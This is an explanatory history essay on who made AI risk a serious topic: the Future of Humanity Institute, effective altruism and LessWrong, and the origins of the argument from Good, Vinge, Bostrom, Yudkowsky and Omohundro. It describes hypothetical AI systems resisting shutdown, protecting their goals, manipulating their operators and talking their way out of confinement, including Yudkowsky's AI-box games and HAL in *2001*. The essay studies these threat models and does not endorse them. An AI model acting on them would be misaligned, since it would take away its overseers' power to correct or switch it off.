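# Who made the world take AI risk seriously: the Future of Humanity Institute, effective altruism and LessWrong

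## Three groups and the dispute over credit

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The worry is that engineers may one day build systems more capable than people at planning, research and persuasion, and that high intelligence doesn't guarantee decent goals. Even without malice, a system with the wrong goal would have reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. If it were more capable than its makers, they might not get a second attempt. The technical work of making systems do what people intend is called AI alignment or AI safety, and work on laws, company rules and treaties is called AI governance.

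Around 2000, AI risk was a topic for internet mailing lists, but legislators and the heads of the largest AI companies now discuss it in public. Awareness of AI risk means how far people outside the founding circles know of the idea and treat it as a serious question, whether or not they agree with it. A computer scientist who has studied the argument and thinks it wrong therefore counts as aware, while one who dismissed it unread does not. Such dismissal was common for a long time. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion.

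Three groups usually come up when people ask who made the world take AI risk seriously: Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the effective altruism movement, and the website LessWrong with its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many commentators call all three "the rationalists", but the name properly refers only to the community around LessWrong.

### The institute

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded it in June 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Its first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist who gave Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of that gift paid for a few researchers for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the earliest hires, counted only three salaried researchers besides the director in the early period, and about 40 staff at the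 peak just before the pandemic (*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024).

Bostrom called the institute's central subject existential risk, meaning a threat that could end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. AI was one of several such threats. FHI's first major project, which had European Union funding, concerned the ethics of human enhancement through drugs and technologies that might improve memory or thinking. Staff talked about AI throughout, but by Sandberg's account it became a major research focus only around 2010, after the AI chapter of a book that Bostrom had begun on existential risk outgrew the rest. FHI held its first conference explicitly on AI in January 2011 and hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. The institute therefore did concentrated work on AI risk for roughly 13 of its 19 years.

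FHI mostly produced writing. Between November 2005 and July 2007, its handful of researchers wrote 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and 5 books. The best-known later books are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord. FHI also surveyed AI researchers about when they expected human-level machines, and it started new organisations. Its Governance of AI Program began in 2017, became its largest team, and left the university in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

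The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement on its website, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in its host, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Sandberg gave a more detailed and more aggrieved version. He said staff invented a unit of effort, "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had approved it.

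Oxford has explained the closure only in general terms, saying that it regularly reviews its research structures and decided to close FHI after one such review. The journalist Tom Ough reported more of the university's side in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, drawing on former staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 and in his letter criticised Bostrom for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. In January 2023, after learning that a critic was about to release a 1996 email in which he had made a racist claim about intelligence, Bostrom published it himself with an apology. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist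 views. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI and that the email had played no part in the closure, and Oxford has not contradicted him. Bureaucracy alone probably does not explain the closure, since the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute devoted to big-picture questions, outlived FHI in the same faculty.

The way FHI ended also affects the evidence, because its own people wrote the fullest accounts of its achievements as obituaries. Sandberg calls his report an epitaph and warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete.

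### The movement

Effective altruism (EA) has no equivalent of a director. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of its founders, described it as two projects in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). The intellectual project uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given unit of resources, where "good" tentatively means wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. The practical project, the social movement, acts on the answers. The definition gives a method for choosing among causes without naming any, whether AI, poverty or animals, so the movement can change which cause it puts first.

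Effective altruism grew out of several projects. In Oxford, Ord helped found Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their earnings to charities they consider effective. According to *History of effective altruism*, 64 people joined in the first year and together pledged $21 million. MacAskill and Ben Todd launched 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, in February 2011. That December, 17 people from the two projects voted on a name for a joint legal entity and chose the Centre for Effective Altruism. The whole movement then became known as effective altruism. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, developed separately and gave rise to Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the largest funder associated with the movement.

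The Oxford group was at first concerned with poverty in the developing world. Ough describes how EA, like Ord, later took up longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. By 2019 more than 3,500 people had taken the pledge, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised, was giving away over $200 million a year across all its causes. The movement produces grants, career changes and new organisations, as well as books and papers, though these are mostly about how to do good, with AI as one application.

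### The website, its readers and MIRI

LessWrong is a public website for essays and discussion about reasoning and, increasingly, AI. Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, started it in February 2009 with posts he had been writing almost daily for Overcoming Bias, a group blog that began in November 2006 and whose other main author was the economist Robin Hanson. These posts, known as the Sequences, are mainly about how to bring one's beliefs closer to reality despite habits such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. The people who gathered to read them, argue and eventually socialise became the rationalists. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* records that a number of users came from SL4, Yudkowsky's earlier mailing list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically improve the human body and mind.

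LessWrong's early traffic was modest, peaking at a little over 15,000 page views a day. Yudkowsky and his colleagues stopped maintaining the site around 2012, and by 2016 activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak, according to Oliver Habryka in *Lightcone Infrastructure*. Habryka's team rebuilt the site in 2017 and has run it since.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is Yudkowsky's non-profit for research on AI safety. It was founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, nine years before LessWrong. Yudkowsky was central to both, so it is easy to confuse MIRI, which has staff and donors, with LessWrong, which has readers. People who credit "the rationalists" with raising the alarm are often thinking of Yudkowsky himself.

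### Why a ranking is hard to make

FHI, effective altruism and LessWrong could do different things because one was an institute, one a movement and one a readership. FHI could hire a philosopher, publish a paper under Oxford's name and send its director to brief a United Nations committee, as it did in October 2015. But it depended on outside funding and couldn't fund others on any scale. Effective altruism could direct money and careers, but only individual members could write books or testify to parliaments, and they usually did so under some other title. Unlike the other two, LessWrong gave students with no connections a place to read the arguments for free and reply to them, though no minister would have quoted it as an authority.

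The groups also differ in how clearly their membership is defined. FHI had a payroll, so it is fairly clear who belonged to it. Effective altruism might mean the 17 voters of 2011, the thousands who took the pledge, or anyone who ever accepted a grant, and a broader definition gives it more credit. Ord was both on FHI's staff and a founder of effective altruism, so *The Precipice* can be credited to either.

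### Three claims to the credit

The case for Yudkowsky and the rationalists rests on their early start and on researchers' testimony. Modern alignment research "grew from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky", according to Transformer, a news site about AI, and many of today's most prominent researchers say that his essays, or his very long Harry Potter fan fiction, helped them decide to join the field. MIRI is also five years older than FHI and eleven years older than the Centre for Effective Altruism. But the organisations' ages don't settle who came first, because by 1998 Bostrom had published a paper on when computers might match the human brain, and by 2001 he was writing about existential risk. The testimony comes from people who joined the field, so it can't show what persuaded the professors and officials who never read LessWrong.

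For Bostrom's admirers, those are the people who matter. Ough writes that FHI's researchers were among the first to bring superintelligent AI into academic journals and onto bestseller lists, and 404 Media headlined its article *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Nick Bostrom's website credits *Superintelligence* with having "helped spark a global conversation about the future of AI". Transformer begins with Yudkowsky but credits a handful of established academics, including Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, with taking the discussion to mainstream machine-learning researchers. However, much of the detailed case for FHI comes from FHI, and Sandberg himself qualifies it. He writes that on many topics the institute was not the only early actor, and that many of its outside associates "contributed the lion's share of field building".

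The blogger Scott Alexander makes the boldest claim, on behalf of effective altruism. In November 2023 he wrote in *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the movement "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing" until famous scientists and executives endorsed it. This can't be literally true, because MIRI had been at work for more than a decade when the movement got its name. But Alexander credits EA with anything it either funded or did, and he admits to "slightly conflating EA, rationalism, and AI doomerism", which lets him count the earlier work of Yudkowsky's circle as effective altruism.

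MacAskill made the more modest claim that in 2016 the movement gave "significant impetus and support" to technical AI safety as it became a mainstream area of machine-learning research. That is much easier to defend, and funding figures support at least the later part of the story. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. That figure comes from Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, but nobody seriously disputes that the movement's donors dominate the field's funding.

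### What FHI "helped incubate"

As the institute wound down, Bostrom wrote that FHI had "helped incubate" the research field of AI safety, the existential risk and rationalist communities, and the effective altruism movement. If so, effective altruism and LessWrong, the other two candidates for the credit, both grew partly out of FHI.

The description of FHI as an incubator fits some groups better than others, and for the rationalists "supporter" is more accurate. FHI backed Overcoming Bias at the start, and Bostrom and Sandberg were listed among its early contributors. FHI also sponsored LessWrong, but its direct contributions there were minimal according to *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, and Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences. *A Brief History of LessWrong*, by LessWrong's team, names Yudkowsky, Hanson "and others" as the people who began Overcoming Bias and does not mention FHI.

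The case that FHI helped incubate effective altruism is stronger because of Ord, though FHI made no obvious contribution to GiveWell. Sandberg also describes influence running both ways, with the movement's habits of comparison shaping what FHI chose to study. In AI safety, FHI hired its first technical specialists about a decade after MIRI began. Sandberg says FHI formalised discussions already going on in a "nascent" community, which is a real contribution but not the same as starting them. The phrase "helped incubate" is vague, because it would be true whether FHI had supplied a twentieth of what these groups needed or half of it. Alexander uses the same verb for effective altruism's part in AI safety.

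Some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Transformer's sentence about Yudkowsky concerns where the ideas began, while Alexander is largely counting who paid and who did the work. It helps to separate five kinds of contribution:

- First statement is setting out the argument that AI could destroy humanity, or an essential step of it, before others had done so.
- Academic standing is getting that argument into journals, university presses and conferences, so that scholars can discuss it without embarrassment.
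- Funding is paying for people to work on the problem, including the choice to spend on it instead of on something else.
- Recruitment is bringing individuals to the point of giving their working lives to it.
- Transmission to institutions is carrying the concern into AI companies, governments and international bodies, whose decisions affect people who have never heard of any of the three groups.

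## Who first set out the argument that AI could destroy humanity

First statement looks like the easiest of the five contributions to settle, because texts carry dates. But the argument that AI could destroy humanity has several steps, and different people wrote them down in different decades. In the form that Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came to defend, it rests on five premises:

1. Machines can come to exceed human intelligence in practically every field.
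2. The rise from human level to far above it may be fast, because AI can take over the work of improving AI.
3. High intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so a brilliant machine needn't want anything that people would call good. This is the orthogonality thesis.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on, keep its goal unchanged and gather resources. This is instrumental convergence.
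5. It is hard to specify a goal that would still be acceptable once a very capable machine pursued it to the limit.

The argument depends on some of the five more than others. Slow progress would give people more chances to notice and fix a bad goal, but some danger would remain. If good goals were easy to specify, most of the danger of an accident would disappear.

Critics often concentrate on the first half of the argument, about intelligence. In a sceptical talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave his own list of six premises, from the existence of thinking minds to recursive self-improvement. All six concern whether a machine could become vastly intelligent and how quickly, and goals come up only in passing. This matters when crediting the argument, because the half about intelligence is much older than most of the half about goals.

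### Machines that design machines

The fear that machines will replace people dates from the Victorian era. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin among the Machines* that people were creating their own successors, and he recommended destroying every machine. Alan Turing applied the idea to computers in 1951. He reasoned that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control. Both passages appear in a timeline of early ideas in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012), the LessWrong username of Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser was writing on the website that Yudkowsky had started, but he traced most of the ideas to texts written before Yudkowsky was born in 1979.

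I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism behind the second premise. He gave a lecture at IBM in December 1958, which the company printed the next year as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of it concerns perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network, but on the last page Good supposed that someone builds a machine, for perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought the result might be "a Utopia or … the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

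Good also expected artificial brains to be of little use until they neared a critical size. The transition from having no very good machine to having a great many superb ones would then be short. He favoured research on ordinary computers partly because it would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt. He guessed that the first really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between the early 1970s and the late 1980s.

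In the passage that later writers quote, from his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

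Despite that proviso, Good was an enthusiast, and he opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He suggested valuing it at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes, though he added that the value might be negative. Yudkowsky has never disputed that the premise came from Good, and his long technical paper on the subject, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, begins by quoting Good's paragraph.

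Good went further in 1970, in an article that lukeprog quotes at length. He answered people who had proposed keeping an operator ready to switch the machine off by saying that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs. Then it could replace them with robots. He concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines. He wanted an association to study the matter and the safeguards to be thoroughly discussed by 1980, but nobody seems to have founded one by then.

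At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "Singularity" to mean the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working. He complained that Good had described the runaway without pursuing its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The complaint is fair to Good's famous paragraph of 1965 but less fair to his other work, since he had written about extermination in 1959 and about a machine outwitting its operators in 1970.

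Vinge added arguments against two proposed safeguards. The first was to confine the machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release. The second was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less able, so competition would favour more dangerous designs. He accepted that human extinction was possible but did not explain why a machine would cause it. He relied instead on analogies with the way people treat animals, which give no way to tell which machines would be dangerous.

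### The Extropians list and SL4

Bostrom and Yudkowsky came to these questions through email discussion lists. The Extropians, transhumanists who were especially optimistic about technology, launched theirs in 1991. According to lukeprog, many ideas that later appeared in the public writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others first came up there. In September 1998, subscribers spent two weeks debating Vinge's idea of the singularity, in an exchange preserved by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Hal Finney opened the debate by questioning whether posthumans would be beyond human understanding, and Vinge and Yudkowsky took part. Yudkowsky's own list, SL4, opened in February 2000 and eventually carried more than 21,000 messages.

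Lists like these make it hard to establish who had an idea first, because members tried out ideas casually and seldom cited one another. The early archive is also incomplete. Subscribers had agreed to keep the first years private, and the surviving public copies begin around 1996. So nobody can rule out that an idea first published in 1998 or 2001 had already been circulating among the Extropians for years.

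Yudkowsky's first contribution, the essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), had little to do with danger. It put Good's intelligence explosion into arithmetic. If computing speed doubles every two years, then once computers as able as people are doing the research, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time the speed has in theory become infinite. The calculation assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought and nothing else, but doublings also depend on factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the researchers do.

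At that stage Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to come as soon as possible, and MIRI's original purpose in 2000 was to hasten AI. In 2008 posts, he recalled having assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and then do it, which meant rejecting the third premise. His book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) shows that he had changed his mind and now saw benevolence as something for engineers to build in. It describes the design an AI would need to be benevolent and the ways its psychology would probably differ from a human's.

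Bostrom (1998) also began with feasibility. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, he defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and estimated when computers might have enough processing power for it. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses carrying signals some 100 times a second. At 5 bits a signal, that is roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had a lower estimate of 10¹⁴, based on the retina. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 could perform 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds doubled every 12 to 18 months, machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The estimate suggested that the first premise could come true within decades, which neither Butler nor Turing had tried to show.

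Danger became a main focus of Bostrom's work in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), the paper that defined existential risk. He dated its first version 2001, the same year as *Creating Friendly AI*. The published version lists sudden ways for humanity to end, roughly in order of probability. "Badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that someone shuts down. Bostrom gave it a single paragraph, in which people tell the machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

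### The premises about goals

Good had told engineers to give machines the aim of serving people, which implies that machines might have some other aim. The orthogonality thesis is the stronger claim that no amount of intelligence will correct a bad aim. Bostrom gave its clearest early statement in a short 2003 conference paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he wrote that a superintelligence could perfectly well have a sole goal that is "something completely arbitrary". He allowed in the same paper that a superintelligence could surpass people in moral thinking, insofar as ethics is a matter of reasoning. The two claims are compatible because a machine might answer every moral question correctly and still not care about the answers.

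This is probably where the argument is most open to a philosophical objection. Some philosophers hold that anyone who truly understands a moral reason is thereby moved by it, and if they are right, a superintelligence would tend towards goodness. Yudkowsky's own early position was close to this. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and stated it with caveats, saying that "more or less" any level of intelligence could go with "more or less" any final goal. A very simple mind, for example, can't hold a very complicated goal. The thesis is also only about what is possible, while the fifth premise covers how likely engineers are to produce a machine with bad goals.

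Good's story of the operators contains an early form of the fourth premise, since his machine protects its power supply without being told to. But Good didn't say why machines in general would do so. In 2003 Bostrom explained one part of the premise, why a machine would keep its goal. Suppose a machine's top goal is X, and it considers changing itself into a machine that wants Y. It judges the change by its effect on X, and because a machine that wants Y will do less for X, it declines to change. Bostrom offered this as good news, because a superintelligence that began friendly would have no reason to stop. The same reasoning means that one with a bad goal would resist having it corrected. He also noted that the argument needn't apply to people, who have competing drives and often no clear top goal. For the same reason, it is weaker for any machine built without an explicit top goal.

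The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who is usually left out of histories of all three groups, set out the general version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of almost any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals, avoid being switched off and acquire resources, unless their makers took care to prevent it. His example was a chess-playing robot. It can't win games while it is off, and more computing power helps it win, so even this modest aim gives it reasons to resist being switched off and to break into other machines. Four years later Bostrom stated the idea as a thesis about agents with a wide range of final goals and called it instrumental convergence.

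The sources for the fifth premise go back to Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands* (1947), which lukeprog includes. Its robots have orders to serve people and guard them from harm, which they carry out by interfering in every part of life and lobotomising those who resist. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* in 1960 that people who can't easily interrupt a machine had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. In 1974, before Yudkowsky was born, the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi came very close to the modern problem in an academic article, arguing that robots would be perfectly safe only if their makers knew all human purposes and needs exactly, including those that future circumstances might bring out.

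Yudkowsky added an engineering account of how the difficulty might arise inside a learning system, most clearly in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed teaching machines to recognise human happiness from facial expressions and to value it. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if such a machine became superintelligent. A tiny molecular picture of a smiling face might satisfy its learned test as well as a smiling person would, and be far easier to make, so the machine might fill the galaxy with such pictures. It would have learned something that matched all its training examples but wasn't what anyone meant. The chapter also contains his best-known line on indifference: the AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it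 can use for something else".

### Who invented the paperclip maximiser?

The most famous illustration of the argument is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky later defined it precisely in *Paperclip maximizer*. The machine scores each state of the world by the number of paperclips in it multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, and it always takes the action it expects to produce the highest total. People don't count toward that total, so they matter to the machine only as a source of atoms or a possible obstacle.

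Yudkowsky made the earliest known mention of the paperclip example on 11 March 2003, when he wrote to the Extropians list about a pure computational intelligence "devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He used the phrase in passing, without introducing it as a new idea. In the same thread he described a theoretical AI design by the researcher Marcus Hutter as superhumanly effective, unalterably hostile and not sentient. Bostrom's version became public about five months later. He presented his paper on ethical issues at a conference in Baden-Baden held from 28 July to 2 August 2003, and it was on his website by 5 August.

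The five-month gap doesn't settle the matter, because authors write conference papers well before they deliver them, and Bostrom may have finished his before March. His references show that he was reading Yudkowsky, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. He also does more with the example, using it first for a machine with an arbitrary goal that would resist any attempt to change that goal, and then for a programming mistake that leads the machine to turn the Earth and "increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. He thus uses one example in a six-page paper to illustrate the third, fourth and fifth premises.

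Yudkowsky has since claimed the idea, saying of its origin on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018, "As far as I know, it's me." In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an older message in which he remembered describing tiny molecules shaped like paperclips, but none seems to have turned up. Bostrom doesn't appear to have made a rival claim. An older version of LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* credited Bostrom's 2003 paper. A later version cited conversations between the two men, and LessWrong then changed that to say Yudkowsky first mentioned the idea on the Extropians list. Press accounts usually credit Bostrom, as in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre.

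Bostrom and Yudkowsky also disagree about what the example means. In Bostrom's paper the programmers give the machine the wrong goal, a failure that researchers now call outer misalignment. Yudkowsky says he had inner misalignment in mind, where the programmers aim at one goal and the machine's internal workings settle on another that looks random from outside. On that reading the paperclips are microscopic shapes that satisfy the machine's goal using the fewest resources. There is nothing in the March 2003 message about where the goal came from, so it supports neither reading. Yudkowsky's 2008 example of smiling faces shows that he was thinking along these lines well before he explained the paperclips this way. It seems fair to credit him with the earliest surviving mention and Bostrom with the first worked-out use. The two may also have invented the example independently, but that would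 be hard to prove because they were in such close touch. Six weeks after the paper went online, Bostrom was the guest in an SL4 chat.

### What the films contain

People often reply that the idea did not need a philosopher or a website, since films had featured murderous computers for decades. Good would have had some sympathy with this view. In 1965 he remarked that people seldom discussed the last invention outside science fiction, and that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

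The films contain less of the argument than people remember. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) comes closest. The ship's computer, HAL, kills most of the crew after learning that two of them mean to disconnect it, because it considers the mission too important to put at risk. This dramatises the fourth premise very well, but HAL doesn't improve itself, and it isn't vastly more intelligent than the astronaut who shuts it down. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military network reaches a new order of intelligence and decides within a microsecond to exterminate humanity, which it sees as a threat. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines farm people for energy after a war between the two sides. These last two films assume the first premise, and contain a little of the second in how quickly things go wrong and a little of the fourth in the machines' motives.

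They mostly leave out the third and fifth premises. The machines in *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* are enemies with human fears and grievances. A viewer might reasonably conclude that the danger begins when a computer becomes conscious and turns against its makers, and could dismiss it because computers don't feel resentment. The paperclip machine feels no resentment and needn't be conscious to do exactly what its goal requires.

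Less famous fiction anticipates the argument much better. In Thomas Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program spreads through computer networks. As lukeprog points out, it learns to make itself more intelligent, seeks resources and its own survival, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Together, the novel and Williamson's story contain something of nearly every premise, so the reply is right that storytellers got to much of the material first. But a story only has to show one machine behaving in a certain way. To worry about machines that don't exist yet, people need a reason to expect such behaviour from most designs. Omohundro and Bostrom tried to supply that reason, which no plot can provide.

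### Dividing the credit

The fear of AI is at least forty years older than any of the three groups. Before Bostrom and Yudkowsky, Turing wrote that machines could surpass people and Good wrote that their rise could be explosive, and both ideas drew on a line of thought that goes back to Butler. Wiener and Versenyi identified the problem of specifying goals, and Omohundro wrote the first general argument for instrumental convergence.

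Some contributions can be credited to one person. Bostrom placed AI within a general theory of existential risk, proved the point about stable goals in print, and gave the third and fourth premises the names people still use. Yudkowsky made the first book-length attempt to work out how to make an AI benevolent, and he saw earlier than most that a learning system might acquire a goal nobody had chosen. In 2002 he twice played a confined AI in a text conversation and persuaded the volunteer guarding him to let the AI out. Bostrom cited this as "preliminary experimental evidence" that confinement might fail. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two volunteers playing a game whose transcripts stayed secret, and Vinge had already made the case by reasoning alone.

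Bostrom and Yudkowsky share credit for the third premise and, above all, for assembling the five into a single argument between about 2001 and 2008. Their contributions are hard to separate because each kept using the other's work. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom took the word "friendliness" from Yudkowsky and suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. A year later Yudkowsky published a more elaborate proposal of the same kind, under which an AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Bostrom later gave that proposal its own section in *Superintelligence*, credited it to Yudkowsky, and also quoted Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The two also wrote a handbook chapter together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

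Readers at the time could distinguish Bostrom from Yudkowsky more easily by their style than by their views. In 2007 Carl Shulman, who later worked with both men, wrote online that AI was the dominant existential risk and recommended starting with two articles by Yudkowsky. One reader agreed but asked for something more rigorous, saying that when he forwarded Yudkowsky's writings to others, "their informality fails to impress". According to blakestacey, a hostile commentator who later quoted the exchange, Shulman replied by asking whether the reader had read Bostrom.

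## How Oxford philosophers gave the argument academic standing

Jason Matheny, who posted as "gaverick" and later worked at FHI, was the reader blakestacey quoted as wanting something more rigorous. He had trouble passing the argument on to others. He had even read the chapter Yudkowsky was writing for Bostrom's Oxford University Press book, but the people he sent it to received it no better than the essays.

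People seldom have time to check an unfamiliar argument, so they look at whether academics have already taken it seriously. A university post means that a panel chose to hire the author, and publication in a journal means that a few specialists thought the paper worth printing. An official can invite an Oxford philosopher to give evidence without having to explain the choice to a superior, which would be harder with a blogger. Academic standing does not make the conclusion true. Referees can check whether a paper about superintelligence is consistent, but they cannot test its claims against a real superintelligence because none exists.

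Informality was only part of the problem. Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), wrote in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* (2010) that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and still hadn't seen "a clear logical argument" for the institute's central fear. Readers who wanted one had to construct it themselves. A more formal tone would have satisfied Matheny's friends but not Goertzel, because the unfamiliar style wasn't what put him off.

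Yudkowsky's readers knew that the journals had their own conventions. *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, a post addressed to the institute, advised reading "hundreds and hundreds" of journal articles until the style of English-speaking philosophy became second nature. Bostrom and his colleagues had already done that reading in their training.

### Extinction in the journals

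In its early years, FHI spent some of its research time building academic standing. Sandberg recalls that staff felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, sometimes on less relevant topics, and that outside faculty sat on the panels that appointed researchers. Work on human extinction had to look like other academic work, with a narrow question and a method that referees would recognise.

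In a short paper in *Nature* in December 2005, Bostrom and the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark estimated how often natural catastrophes destroy planets. Physicists had argued that particle accelerators wouldn't destroy the Earth, partly because similar collisions in nature hadn't destroyed it in 4.5 billion years. Bostrom and Tegmark pointed out that every observer lives on a planet that has survived, however often planets perish, so survival alone is weak evidence of safety. They instead used the date of the Earth's formation. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would find themselves on planets that formed early in cosmic history, before the destruction had spread, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

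Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand made a more general point in 2010. Suppose an argument A gives a tiny probability for a disaster X. The argument might be wrong, so the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

If experts calculate a risk of one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake can easily add more to the total risk than the calculated figure does. Even if the risk were only one in ten thousand when the calculation is wrong, the total would be about a hundred times the published figure.

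Both papers made the end of humanity a subject on which scholars could reach results and have others correct them, though neither paper is about AI. Critics could fairly object that this academic standing came from physics and probability, and that FHI then used it to support a much more speculative claim about machines.

In July 2008, FHI included AI among the global catastrophic risks discussed at a conference in Oxford, where Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. The book *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out that year, with two chapters by Yudkowsky and a foreword by Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) recounts that Rees, in his own 2003 book, had placed the leading singularity writers at or beyond "the visionary fringe". The 2008 book covered many dangers, so his foreword doesn't show that he had changed his mind about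 AI, but four years later he helped found CSER, the Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, including those from AI.

The Oxford volume also brought Yudkowsky's work to university students. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig cited his chapter when they discussed the risks of AI in the 2009 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook. Yudkowsky had no university post or degree, and it seems unlikely that they would have cited the same text if he had only posted it to a mailing list.

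FHI's Oxford affiliation carried more weight outside the university than inside it, though few outsiders knew this. An academic from another department told Ough that the university's philosophers "didn't have much regard for" FHI. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, explained that the faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

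### Asking the experts

FHI also gathered opinions from people with more technical authority than its own staff. At the 2008 conference, it informally surveyed attendees on the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimates were 5% for human extinction caused by superintelligent AI and 19% for extinction from any cause. The respondents were not a neutral sample, since they had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes.

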